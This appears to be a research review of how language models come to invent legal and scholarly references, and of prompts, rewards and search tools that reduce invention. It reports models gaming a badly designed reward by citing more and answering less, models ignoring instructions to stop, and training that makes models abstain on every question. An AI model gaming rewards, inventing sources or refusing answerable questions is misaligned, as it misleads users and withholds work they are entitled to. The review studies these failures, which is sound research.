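Naboulsi also tested whether a model's internal activity differs between real and fabricated references. The test used 4,587 references from the answers of Tülu-3-8B, one of the post-trained Llama models. Naboulsi averaged one layer's activity over the words of each reference, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on these averages to tell fabricated references from real ones. On references from questions it hadn't seen, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.886, which means that given one fabricated and one real reference, it would pick out the fabricated one about 89% of the time.

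Naboulsi trained another probe on 4,026 true and false statements about science and common misconceptions. It separated true from false in new statements of that kind with an AUROC of 0.947, but it scored 0.434 at separating real references from invented ones, no better than probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. So the signal that distinguishes invented references in this model differs from the one that distinguishes false statements in general.

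Naboulsi explicitly rejects the conclusion that the model knows it is making the reference up. A famous title that appeared thousands of times in the training data may produce different activity from a newly assembled string, and a probe can detect that difference whether or not anything in the model uses it. The probe also reads the activity while the model writes the reference, after the decision to give one. Nguyen and colleagues measured their signal before the first word, so the two results are not interchangeable.

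Part of the 0.886 may come from the probe detecting the prompt or subject rather than fabrication itself, since internal activity reflects both and fabrication rates vary with them. Naboulsi tried to rule out one such shortcut, the difficulty of the question, and a probe for difficulty scored only 0.522. But the measure of difficulty was crude, with five levels based on how often the base model gave any reference at all for that question. The labels also came from the imperfect AI judge, and the budget allowed only a compressed copy of the 8-billion-parameter model instead of the planned 70-billion one.

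Even a probe that perfectly detected a model's internal signal that it lacks a reference wouldn't show whether the model invents one because it follows the request literally or because training rewarded answers that look well sourced. The signal could be present in either case.

### A judge that counts citations

The remaining experiment tested whether a judge who doesn't check that references exist would prefer the answers of post-trained models. Naboulsi built a simple preference model with four features of an answer as inputs: the number of references, whether their format was correct, whether the author names looked plausible, and whether the venues looked plausible. None of the inputs indicated whether the references existed. Naboulsi trained the model on 14,400 answers from the Llama families, then used it to compare 3,600 pairs of answers, each with one from the OLMo-2 base model and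 one from its final version. It preferred the final version in 86% of pairs.

Almost all of that preference came from the number of references. In the 904 pairs where both answers had the same number, the rate fell to 52%. All but 48 of those pairs were ties. A rule that picks the answer with more references, and chooses at random when the numbers are equal, could score at most 87% on the full set, so the other three features contributed almost nothing.

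This makes it plausible that training rewards answers for looking well referenced, since a reward for citing more is easy to create by accident. But the preference model seems to have learned from the difference between base and post-trained answers, without human ratings. If so, its preference for post-trained answers is partly a result of how it was trained. The experiment doesn't show that human raters, or the reward models that companies use, favor answers with more references.

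### Paying a model to cite

A direct test has to change the reward. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on yes-or-no questions from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. The model wrote eight answers to each question. Software scored each answer on its number of citations (which had the most weight), number of legal terms, and length, but not on whether it was correct. Training then made the answers that scored above the average for their question more likely.

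The table compares the model before and after training on 320 new questions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per answer | 0.056 | 0.609 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.094 | 1.075 |
| Words per answer | 107 | 193 |
| Answers that gave a yes or no in the required format | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |

Citations rose about elevenfold, although the prompt included no request for them. It described the model as a careful legal analyst and specified that the response should finish with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". Since the model wasn't following an instruction to cite, rewarding citations, legal terms and length together is enough to make a model cite more without a request.

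Most answers also became noncommittal, which Sahoo and Shenk call strategic abstention. In this report, abstention means stating that one lacks an answer, whereas the model wrote at length without reaching one. Sahoo and Shenk give a short proof that a model gains nothing by committing to an answer under a reward of this kind. The length limit may also have contributed. The software stopped every answer at 256 tokens, but the reward kept rising with length beyond that point, and the yes or no had to come last. By the end of training the average answer was exactly 256 tokens long, so the cut-off may simply have removed the final line. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge this and haven't yet rerun the test with a higher limit.

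The larger gap, for the question of fabrication, is that the researchers didn't look up the cases, so the quality of the citations behind the elevenfold rise is unknown. In a smaller test of 84 questions, their software found twelve case names after training. Five were *Boxx v. Long*. Another, *Bowers v. Hardy*, resembles *Bowers v. Hardwick*, a 1986 Supreme Court case. All twelve passed an automatic check, but for a bare case name that check only requires each party's name to have at least three letters. *Pruitt v. Lakemont Rentals* would also pass. The software also kept only one word per party, so *Shoe v. Washington* was probably *International Shoe v. Washington*, a real case.

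The reward also combined three features, and no comparison run rewarded length alone. A model that writes nearly twice as much may cite more just because its answers are longer. The experiment covers one model, one training run and one set of weights, and Sahoo and Shenk designed the reward to be bad. It shows what such a reward can do, but commercial assistants may never have been trained with one like it.

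### Obedience or reward

The fabrication rate is higher on questions with no source, which suggests that missing knowledge still explains much of why some references are wrong and others aren't. But it can't explain the large change between a base model and its post-trained versions.

Literal obedience and rewarded appearance both predict that demanding citations will make post-trained models fabricate more, so Naboulsi's prompt experiment can't distinguish between them, as Naboulsi acknowledges. The early rise is hard to explain by reward because it followed training on examples alone, while the rise in citations that Sahoo and Shenk produced is hard to explain by obedience because it occurred without a request for them. The two explanations may also overlap in practice, because people who rate answers tend to reward a model for doing what the user asked.

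Demanding a citation doesn't force a model to invent one. In the test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests, while most models declined almost none. Differences in training are the most likely reason, but the test doesn't show which part of the training matters.

Developers could distinguish between the explanations by giving three copies of one chat model the same further training with different rewards. They would ignore citations when rewarding the first copy, reward the second for every citation, and reward the third only for citations confirmed by a database. Each copy would then answer the same questions with and without a demand for citations, and someone would look up every reference. If the second copy invents more references than the third, rewarding unchecked citations is a cause. If all three invent references equally often when a prompt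 demands sources, and hardly ever otherwise, literal obedience is enough to explain the invented references.

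## Getting a model to say that it has no source

Telling a model that it may answer "no source" works well for some models and hardly at all for others. In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) gave six chat models a list of court rulings that included the option "none of these". When the right ruling was missing, the models still picked a wrong one in 38% to 86% of cases. Training can do more. A reward that ranks "I don't know" above a wrong answer has more than halved wrong answers to short factual questions, although it can also make a model refuse to answer anything. No published experiment appears to have applied such a reward to references.

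### "None of these" as an option

Demir worked with CaseHOLD, a collection of passages from US court opinions. Each passage cites an earlier case, and the model has to pick that case's holding (the point of law it decided) from five candidates. Demir used 5,314 passages and gave each a sixth option, which was that none of the listed holdings was correct. The sixth option was the right answer for 1,670 passages, because Demir had replaced the correct holding with a similarly worded one from another case.

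The last column of the table covers both kinds of passage and follows from the published rates.

| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Abstained although the right one was there | Wrong holdings, all passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Chat models* | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% | 18.7% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 61.6% | 7.0% | 34.4% |
| Mistral Small | 65.1% | 7.7% | 37.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% | 36.0% |
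| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% | 41.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% | 48.5% |
| *Decision models* | | | |
| Jev | 30.1% | 26.2% | 18.1% |
| d1-ultra | 41.0% | 9.5% | 19.9% |
| pplx-decider | 56.5% | 1.8% | 25.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 60.8% | 9.5% | 35.3% |

The company TypeSafe introduced a new kind of product, the decision model, with Jev in September 2026. Decision models run on language models but return a probability for each option instead of text. Jev was the most cautious model in the test, and as a result it wrongly abstained on 26.2% of the passages that had a right answer.

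Despite that caution, Jev chose a wrong holding about as often as Gemini over all the passages, because it was worse at recognizing the right holding when it was there. The right holding was missing 31% of the time in this test. If it were missing less than about 25% of the time, Jev would choose more wrong holdings than Gemini and still abstain far more often.

Every holding on the list is real, so a wrong pick in this test is a misattribution. The test therefore measures how readily a model commits to a source, which isn't quite the same as how readily it invents one. The question also implied that one of the holdings was correct, by asking which "is the one" the court gave. All the chat models were cheap models rather than their makers' flagships, and they ran on their lowest reasoning setting (GPT-4o-mini has no such setting).

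Asking a model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem by itself. In a pilot with 1,000 passages, GPT-6 Luna also stated its confidence. When none of the holdings was right and it picked one anyway, its confidence averaged 91%. Discarding every answer below 90% confidence removed many wrong picks, but Demir points out that finding a suitable cut-off requires passages with known answers.

### Told to stop, and arguing anyway

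Telling a model to stop is stronger than giving it an extra option. In *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) gave eight models invented trade-secret disputes, each written as a list of factors such as "agreed not to disclose". The model had to argue for the plaintiff, then the defendant, then the plaintiff again, each time using the factors that the dispute shared with a precedent. In 30 of the disputes there were no shared factors. The prompt gave the exact sentence to write in that situation and told the model to stop there instead of making up an argument.

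GPT-4o stopped in 26 of the 30, Qwen's QwQ in 17, Llama 4 Maverick in 15, a distilled version of DeepSeek's R1 in 7 and Llama 3 70B in 1. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 3 8B never stopped. In one of its chains of reasoning, the DeepSeek model wrote that it should stop if there were no common factors, but the argument it then gave presented two factors as shared.

Most of the unwanted arguments used factors that were in the case files. The models followed the main instruction and ignored its exception, but they mostly did not invent facts. An "always cite" prompt with a clause about missing sources also combines an instruction with an exception. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the disputes were artificial, so the figures are weak evidence about a current flagship model. The spread from 0 to 26 is still a good reason to test any such clause on the model that will run it.

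Models from 2023 abstained even less on legal questions. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 whether a named case was real, and their abstention rate was zero. Many of them did abstain when asked for a quotation, so a demand for precision sometimes leads a model to admit that it has no answer instead of inventing one.

Models also appear to cite less in subjects they have learned less about, but not by enough to prevent hallucinations. In the Japanese bar exam answers that Choi and colleagues checked, the models mentioned the fewest laws and precedents in criminal procedure (278), yet that subject had the highest share of hallucinated mentions, at 41.4%.

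Models may be more likely to abstain when they can choose that option from a list than when they have to write it. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, told IBM's small Granite model to answer "only if you are certain" and otherwise to reply "I Don't Know". On multiple-choice medical questions that included "I Don't Know" as a fifth option, the untrained model chose it 6.6% of the time and got 48.6% wrong. On math problems with free-form answers, it wrote "I Don't Know" in 0.03% of cases and got 54% wrong. The questions differed in subject as well as format, so the comparison is only suggestive.

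### Rewriting an "always cite" prompt

The law firm's original instruction was "You are a senior lawyer. Always cite the exact case." A version that allows an empty citation could read:

> Answer the client's question. Then add a line that starts with "Case:". If you can name a real case that supports the answer, name it there. If you can't, write "Case: none I can name." That is a complete answer, and it is better than naming a wrong case.

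Replacing "always" with "if you can" has the best support, because Naboulsi found that a formal demand for citations raises fabrication in post-trained models.

The last sentence resembles Naboulsi's uncertainty prompt, which reduced fabrication mostly by making models cite less. Kalai and colleagues found that leading models scored better when the prompt stated a one-point penalty for errors. This change should reduce invented cases, but it will probably also remove some real ones.

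The evidence for giving the model an exact phrase to write is mixed. It worked for GPT-4o in the trade-secret disputes and failed completely for three other models. Diep found that telling models specifically when to be honest restored far more admissions than a general appeal to honesty, though the models were admitting to being an AI. But GPT-4.1 filled in bibliographic fields that Niimi had allowed it to leave empty.

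Dropping "You are a senior lawyer" rests on the weakest evidence, since nobody has tested whether the role makes a model invent cases.

No experiment supports putting the case on a separate line, but doing so has practical benefits. The client still gets an answer about repainting when the line is empty, so if the model wrongly abstains, the lawyer only has to search for the case. The firm can also count empty lines automatically. The wording "none I can name" is better than "there is no such case", which would be a claim about the law that a closed-book model can't support.

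Nobody has tested the whole prompt either. A firm could test it with a few dozen questions, half of which have a relevant case that its lawyers already know.

### A reward for "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) changed the training instead of the prompt. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared it with a reward that gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

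The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times. It then compares each answer's reward *r* with the rewards of the whole group:

advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If one answer in a group of two abstains and the other is wrong, both get −1 under the two-valued reward. Both rewards equal the mean, so both advantages are 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. Under the three-valued reward, the abstaining answer gets 0 and the wrong one gets −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the abstaining answer has an advantage of (0 + 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and the wrong one has −1.

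Adding a correct answer to the group changes the picture:

| Group | Answer | Advantage, two-valued reward | Advantage, three-valued reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two answers | Abstains | 0 | +1 |
| | Wrong | 0 | −1 |
| Three answers | Correct | +1.41 | +1.22 |
| | Abstains | −0.71 | 0 |
| | Wrong | −0.71 | −1.22 |

Under the two-valued reward, abstaining never has a positive advantage, and it has a negative one whenever another answer in the group is correct, so the model learns to stop abstaining. Under the three-valued reward, abstaining has a positive advantage when the group contains more wrong answers than correct ones, and a negative one when it contains more correct answers than wrong ones.

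By the same logic, an answer with probability *p* of being correct has an expected reward of *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1. If the reward for abstaining is *r*, abstaining has the higher expected reward when *p* is below (1 + *r*)/2, which is 50% for *r* = 0. *TIAR* (2026) describes a method by Wu and others in which the user states a risk level *t* and the reward for abstaining is 2*t* − 1. Abstaining is then better exactly when *p* is below *t*, so the training reward includes the confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues proposed for test questions.

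Wei and colleagues trained two open models on a question set called CRAG, then tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives the closed-book averages for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Examples that include "I don't know" | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% |
| Two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
| Three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

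The three-valued reward removed about 30 wrong answers for every correct one it lost. For Qwen2.5 7B the ratio was about 12 to 1. Training on example answers taught the Llama model to abstain almost as often, but it abstained on many questions it would have answered correctly, and so lost more than a third of its correct answers. When the model could also read retrieved documents, the three-valued reward raised the share of correct answers on CRAG from 48.8% to 56.6% and cut wrong ones from 43.5% to 19.4%.

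Wei and colleagues also tried other rewards for abstaining, again with documents on CRAG. With a reward of −0.5, 26.9% of answers were wrong. With +0.5, 15.8% were wrong, but the share of correct answers fell from 56.6% to 50.5%. Using a score that subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, they conclude that 0 is best. But +0.5 is better if a wrong answer does more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a correct one does good, and most lawyers would put the harm of an invented case well above that.

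### When the reward produces silence

The three-valued reward can also make a model abstain too often. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, used it to train the same Llama model on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions. Abstention rose rapidly in the first steps while correct answers declined. With the smallest batches they tried, the model soon abstained on every question. All the answers in a group then had the same reward, so every advantage was zero and the model stopped learning.

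Gao and colleagues trace this to the groups that contain only wrong and abstaining answers. These were the most common groups from which the model could learn about abstaining, and abstaining always gets the higher reward in them. Lowering the reward for abstaining doesn't help there, because the formula for the advantage divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If a group is evenly split between abstaining answers at −0.9 and wrong answers at −1, the mean is −0.95, the standard deviation is 0.05, and abstaining still has an advantage of +1.

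Their remedy, KARL, makes the reward for abstaining depend on the group of answers to the same question. If at least one answer is correct, the model evidently can answer the question, so abstaining gets −1, the same as a wrong answer. If none is correct, abstaining gets +1. Training has two stages. In the first, half of the questions use a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so for those questions, groups with no correct answers have no effect on training. The second stage applies the group-dependent reward to all questions.

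The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on NaturalQuestions and on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions that the training did not include. Each cell gives the percentages of correct, abstaining and wrong answers.

| Training | NaturalQuestions | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| None, prompt only | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 55.8 / 0.3 / 43.9 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 56.3 / 0 / 43.7 | 66.0 / 0 / 34.0 |
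| Fixed three-valued reward | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 39.0 / 57.0 / 4.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 57.7 / 32.8 / 9.5 |

KARL keeps many of the correct answers that the fixed reward loses, but it also gives more wrong ones. The fixed reward is still the better choice if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a correct one does good on NaturalQuestions, or more than 3.4 times as much on BioASQ. KARL also preserves accuracy only relative to the untrained model, since a reward for correct answers alone reached 56.3% on NaturalQuestions.

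KARL also treats a single lucky answer as knowledge. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly and tries eight times, it has a 57% chance of being right at least once. If it is, the reward then penalizes the model for abstaining on a question it would usually get wrong.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) addresses the same failure when training models that search. It raises the reward for abstaining on questions the model seldom gets right and lowers that reward when the model's overall behavior drifts toward collapse. According to *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), the collapse can also disable the penalty that normally keeps a model close to its starting version.

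Jha and colleagues tested the widest range of reward sizes. They trained Granite (2 billion parameters) and Qwen3 4B on multiple-choice medical questions. The second column gives the confidence below which abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering, calculated from the formula above. The other two columns give the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

| Reward for abstaining | Abstaining pays below | Granite 2B | Qwen3 4B |
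|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the same reward of 0.3 clearly affected the two models differently. It made Granite stop answering entirely and made the other model usefully cautious. Granite may not have been malfunctioning. It got fewer than half of the questions right without training, so there may have been hardly any on which it was more than 65% likely to be correct.

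The results were different for math problems with free-form answers. Granite almost never wrote "I don't know" before training, so the reward had nothing to reinforce, and the model still never abstained afterward. Jha and colleagues then tried training it, before the reward training, on examples in which a random 30% of the answers were "I don't know". With this extra step, Granite abstained on 39% of the problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong, which was about half the untrained model's error rate. With reward training alone, it got 66% right and 34% wrong, so the extra step prevented 8 wrong answers per hundred but lost 31 correct ones.

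### Rewards that check references

Some researchers do reward models for citing references that exist, but mostly models that search for sources. *DR Tulu* (2025) bases part of the reward on the share of an answer's citations that lead to a text the model has retrieved, and other parts on whether that text supports the claim. This is better than a reward that just counts citations, because an invented citation lowers the score. But an answer that honestly cites nothing gets 0 on the first part, while one with a single real citation and nine invented ones gets 0.1.

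*ATTRICITE* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to find the paper that an author cited in a given passage. The model has to select a paper from its search results, so it can't make one up. The reward has two values, so choosing the wrong paper scores no worse than finding nothing.

A judge model comes closest to rewarding a model for admitting that a source is missing. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) started from 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. They paired each question with passages that did not always include the supporting one, and had four models answer. When the supporting passage was missing, they ranked an abstention above any answer, even a correct one. The resulting 1,220 comparisons also covered faithfulness and completeness. They used 940 of these to train judge models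 and kept the rest for development and testing.

Before this training, most general-purpose models did only slightly better than chance at such judgments on a separate, non-legal test. They tended to pick the shorter reply. Because abstentions are short, a judge that favors short replies could appear to favor honesty. Franzone and colleagues got much better results after balancing the lengths of the replies, and their best setup scored 25.6 points higher than the untrained judge. They did not use it to train a model that answers questions, so it is unknown whether such a judge would reduce invented cases.

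The laboratories' own rules are broader. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) say that it covers honesty and factuality among many other things, and they introduce tests of how well models follow it. A general honesty score would be of limited use to the law firm, which needs to know how often a model invents a case when the prompt demands one, and how often it withholds a case it could have named. Topaz and colleagues come close to measuring the first rate for biomedical papers.

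Anyone who measures this also has to decide what counts as abstaining. *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark that covers legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, checks separately whether a source exists and whether it supports the claim. But its definition of abstention includes statements that express uncertainty about what an authority says. An assistant that invents a case, *Pruitt v. Lakemont Rentals*, and adds "I'm not certain what the court held" might meet that definition, even though it has still given the lawyer a false citation.

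### What a needless abstention costs

A low rate of wrong citations means little without the rate of false abstention. Before any training, Alibaba's Qwen3 8B picked a wrong holding in 21.8% of Demir's passages that had no right answer, a lower rate than that of any model in the table above. But it also abstained on 58.1% of the passages that had a right answer, too often to be useful as a research tool.

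Demir weighs the two errors by *k*, the harm of a wrong citation divided by the harm of an unnecessary human check. One method in the study accepts Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider, a cheap decision model from Perplexity, picks the same option. This method reduced wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of passages but raised unnecessary checks from 3.0% to 12.7%. The trade is worthwhile if *k* is above roughly 1.1, so almost any lawyer should accept it.

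Reducing wrong citations further means sending more passages to a person. At *k* = 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sends more than half of the passages to a person and leaves wrong citations in about 2% or fewer. Demir knows of no study that estimates *k* for legal research. *k* must vary a great deal, since a wrong case in internal notes may waste an hour, while one in a court filing can lead to sanctions.

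### From short questions to references

Asking for one supporting case is much like asking a short factual question, and training a model to abstain on one subject carries over to others. When Wei and colleagues trained on a single question set, wrong answers also fell on three other sets and on school math problems. Franzone and colleagues trained judges mostly on Victorian criminal law, and the judges also got better at evaluating answers about US law, improving by 16.2 points on a set of questions about housing statutes.

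References are harder to train on, partly because a guessed case name is almost never a real case. In the medical test, each question had four options and the model made eight attempts, so even blind guessing would produce at least one correct answer 90% of the time. Nearly every group of attempts therefore gave the model some reason to keep answering. With references on obscure topics, most groups would contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and groups like these led the Llama model to stop answering.

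The opposite failure is just as possible, because most of the models that Topaz and colleagues tested hardly ever declined to give a reference. As the math problems showed, a reward can't reinforce abstentions that a model doesn't produce. Developers would probably have to start with a prompt or examples that get the model to abstain some of the time.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a reward with only three outcomes is also less suited to long answers. Suppose an answer contains three references, each with an independent 80% chance of being real, and a single invented one makes the whole answer wrong. The chance that all three are real is 51%, so the expected reward is barely above zero. With four references it drops to −0.18, and the model would do better to abstain, even though each reference is well worth giving on its own. The reward should therefore score each reference separately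 and let the model leave some blank.

The quality of the checking also limits what such training can achieve. A short question comes with a known answer, but a reference has to be looked up in indexes that miss some real works. Naser's software, for example, rejected many references that turned out to be genuine. Training a model against that checker would teach it false abstention, because it would learn to avoid real sources that are poorly indexed.

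It is also unclear whether a model trained to abstain would still do so when a prompt forbids it. Jha and colleagues told the model in every prompt to abstain if it wasn't certain. A model trained only on such prompts might still name a case when the system prompt reads "Always cite the exact case", because that instruction rules out the answer it learned to give. Training would have to include demands like that and still reward admitting to having no source more than inventing one.

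## Whether search and checking remove the problem

Search removes most fabricated references, but many of the real sources that replace them don't support the answer. In a test of two late-2025 models on research questions, search cut the share of claims with a faulty reference from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. But GPT-5.2 misattributed claims to real sources about as often with search as without it. Automated checkers can catch nearly all citations to nonexistent cases before a lawyer files a document, but they miss many wrong page numbers and raise false alarms. The prompt still affects whether a model searches and what it may do when it finds nothing.

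### From recalling a reference to copying one

Suppose the law firm's assistant can search the web. When the client asks about repainting, the model decides whether to search. If it does, it writes a query such as "Ohio security deposit repainting appeal", and a search engine returns a few pages. The software adds text from those pages to the conversation, and the model writes its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

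The model still writes the reference one token at a time. But the name and number of a real case now appear earlier in the conversation, so the model will most likely copy them, even if it never memorized the case.

The weak point is now whether the case supports the claim. The search might return a real Ohio decision about damage by a pet, and the assistant might cite it for a rule about repainting. Checking that the case exists won't catch this misattribution.

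In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, and put 1,000 of the users' prompts to four models directly. About 95% or more of the web addresses the models cited came from the search results, and 1% to 2% appeared to be invented. The search engine had returned some of those apparently invented addresses, so part of the 1% to 2% may be checking error.

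Claims matched the cited pages less reliably. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of the claims matched a page that the model had retrieved but never cited. Another 15% to 20% or more matched no retrieved page.

### The same questions with and without search

The best comparison comes from *HalluHard*, which tested two of its models with and without search. Every question included an instruction to support factual claims with citations, so the demand for citations stayed the same. A judge model then looked up and read each source.

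The table covers the research questions. The middle column follows from subtracting the faulty references from all failures.

| Model | Search | Faulty reference | Sound reference, unsupported claim | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | Off | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| | On | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Off | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| | On | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

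Faulty references fell by more than three quarters in both models. Misattribution hardly changed in GPT-5.2 and halved in Opus. It persists partly because many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the search results. A model that has seen only an abstract can name the paper correctly and still guess at its contents.

Search helped less with legal questions. The overall failure rate fell from 44.8% to 33.0% for Opus but rose from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT-5.2. These totals combine both kinds of failure, so invented cases may still have become rarer.

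Xu and colleagues found no benefit from search. Across their 13 models, the average share of invented references was 52.7% with search off and 54.8% with it on. GPT-5's share rose from 42.5% to 59.0%. However, they switched on search and step-by-step reasoning together, through an intermediary service, and they warn that this setup doesn't represent each company's own search tools. They also told the models to work "based on your knowledge" of the field, which does little to prompt a search. The result is weak evidence against search, but it does show that turning on a search setting doesn't guarantee fewer invented references.

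### Real sources that don't support the answer

Misattribution is common even when nobody asks for citations. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked ten models with search 11,200 questions from online forums. The system prompt didn't specify a number or format for citations, but 93% of the answers contained them. The researchers downloaded the cited pages where they could and had GPT-4o-mini compare each page with the sentence that cited it. Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% seriously distorted the source or had no basis in it. The rate ranged from 12.3% for a Claude Haiku model to 44.9%, and was 42.3% for GPT-5.

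Those rates may be somewhat too high, because a sentence can have several links that support it only when taken together. But the judge agreed well with human annotators, and the differences between models are too large to dismiss.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three commercial legal research tools on more than 200 queries in a preregistered study, *Hallucination-Free?*. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" for one of the tools. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the queries, less often than GPT-4 without a legal database.

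Magesh and colleagues counted any answer that contained a false statement or falsely claimed a source's support, so these figures aren't rates of fabricated references. They are also out of date, since the products have changed. The advertisement could have been true in the narrow sense that every link led to a real document. In a trial query, the LexisNexis tool applied the abortion standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, a real case that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

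Retrieval is hard in law because search systems mostly look for similar wording, and a passage with the right words may come from the wrong state or from before a change in the law. Some questions also have no settled answer to retrieve. Even with search, Westlaw's tool invented a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules.

### Where invention can still enter

The simplest way search can fail to prevent invented references is that the model doesn't use it. On the same 1,000 prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for 83% and GPT-5.3-chat for 14%. Many of those prompts needed no search, and the models did better on the questions they chose to answer from memory. But a user who sees a search feature may wrongly assume that the model looked up every reference.

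A search can also fail because of a paywall or a website that blocks automated visitors. The best recent evidence on what happens after a failed search is reassuring. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked five tools to find every article that mentions the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern. Their earlier review had identified 102. The tools ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the prompt required evidence that the phrase appeared in each article.

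The coding agent Codex found 42 of the articles without a university library login and 82 with one, while Claude Code found 15 and 79. The tools gave shorter lists without the login, but every article they named exists. In a sixth search, which the researchers excluded because the tool had used their published dataset, Google's NotebookLM reported a nonexistent article with a DOI that belongs to an unrelated paper.

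Demanding more sources than the search has found is riskier. In *CiteLLM* (2026), ChatGPT had internet access and had to supply five real references for each sentence of a manuscript. It often gave invalid or invented ones. The paper did not compare this with a request for fewer references, so the number requested may not have been the cause.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links in reports by two deep research agents, which run many searches before writing. It counted a link as invented if it was dead and the Internet Archive had no copy. By that measure, the agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for eight models with ordinary search.

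That gap comes entirely from Google's agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It gave 113 links per report and invented 13.3% of them, or about 15 per report. OpenAI's agent gave 41 links per report and invented 3.5%, a lower rate than the average for ordinary search. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, though they couldn't confirm this. An invented link doesn't always mean an invented source, because a model can garble the address of a real page.

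Models that search can get details wrong too. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test of bibliographic entries, the models searched for more than 97% of the recent papers but got only 65% of the fields right.

### Ninety-two legal documents

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested whether newer models invent fewer cases when they draft court documents. The researchers collected real filings that contained invented citations and worked out prompts that could have produced them. They gave 92 such prompts to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They don't mention a search tool, so the models were probably writing from memory.

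The models produced more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in CourtListener and the subscription database Westlaw. About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models were hallucinated. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. That rise is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.001).

Newer models also gave more citations per document. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and the median case it cited had over 500 later citations, compared with 105 for one GPT-4o version. Citing obscure cases can't explain why GPT-5.1 did worse, because the GPT-4o models cited the most varied cases and had the lowest rates of invented citations.

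These rates are far below most others for closed-book models. In an earlier test that Naser cites, Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of the references in short literature reviews, and GPT-4 invented 18%. Naboulsi found fabrications in more than half of the answers to legal questions that included a demand for citations.

One reason is that Liu and colleagues report a rate per citation rather than per document, and the documents averaged about 11 citations. If errors were independent, 13% of documents of that length would contain at least one invented case at a rate of 1.23%, and 53% would at a rate of 6.57%.

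The definition of a hallucinated citation was also narrower than in *HalluHard* and the test of commercial legal tools. A citation counted as hallucinated only if the case didn't exist or if its name and number belonged to different cases. A real case with a misstated holding passed, but the other two tests would have counted it.

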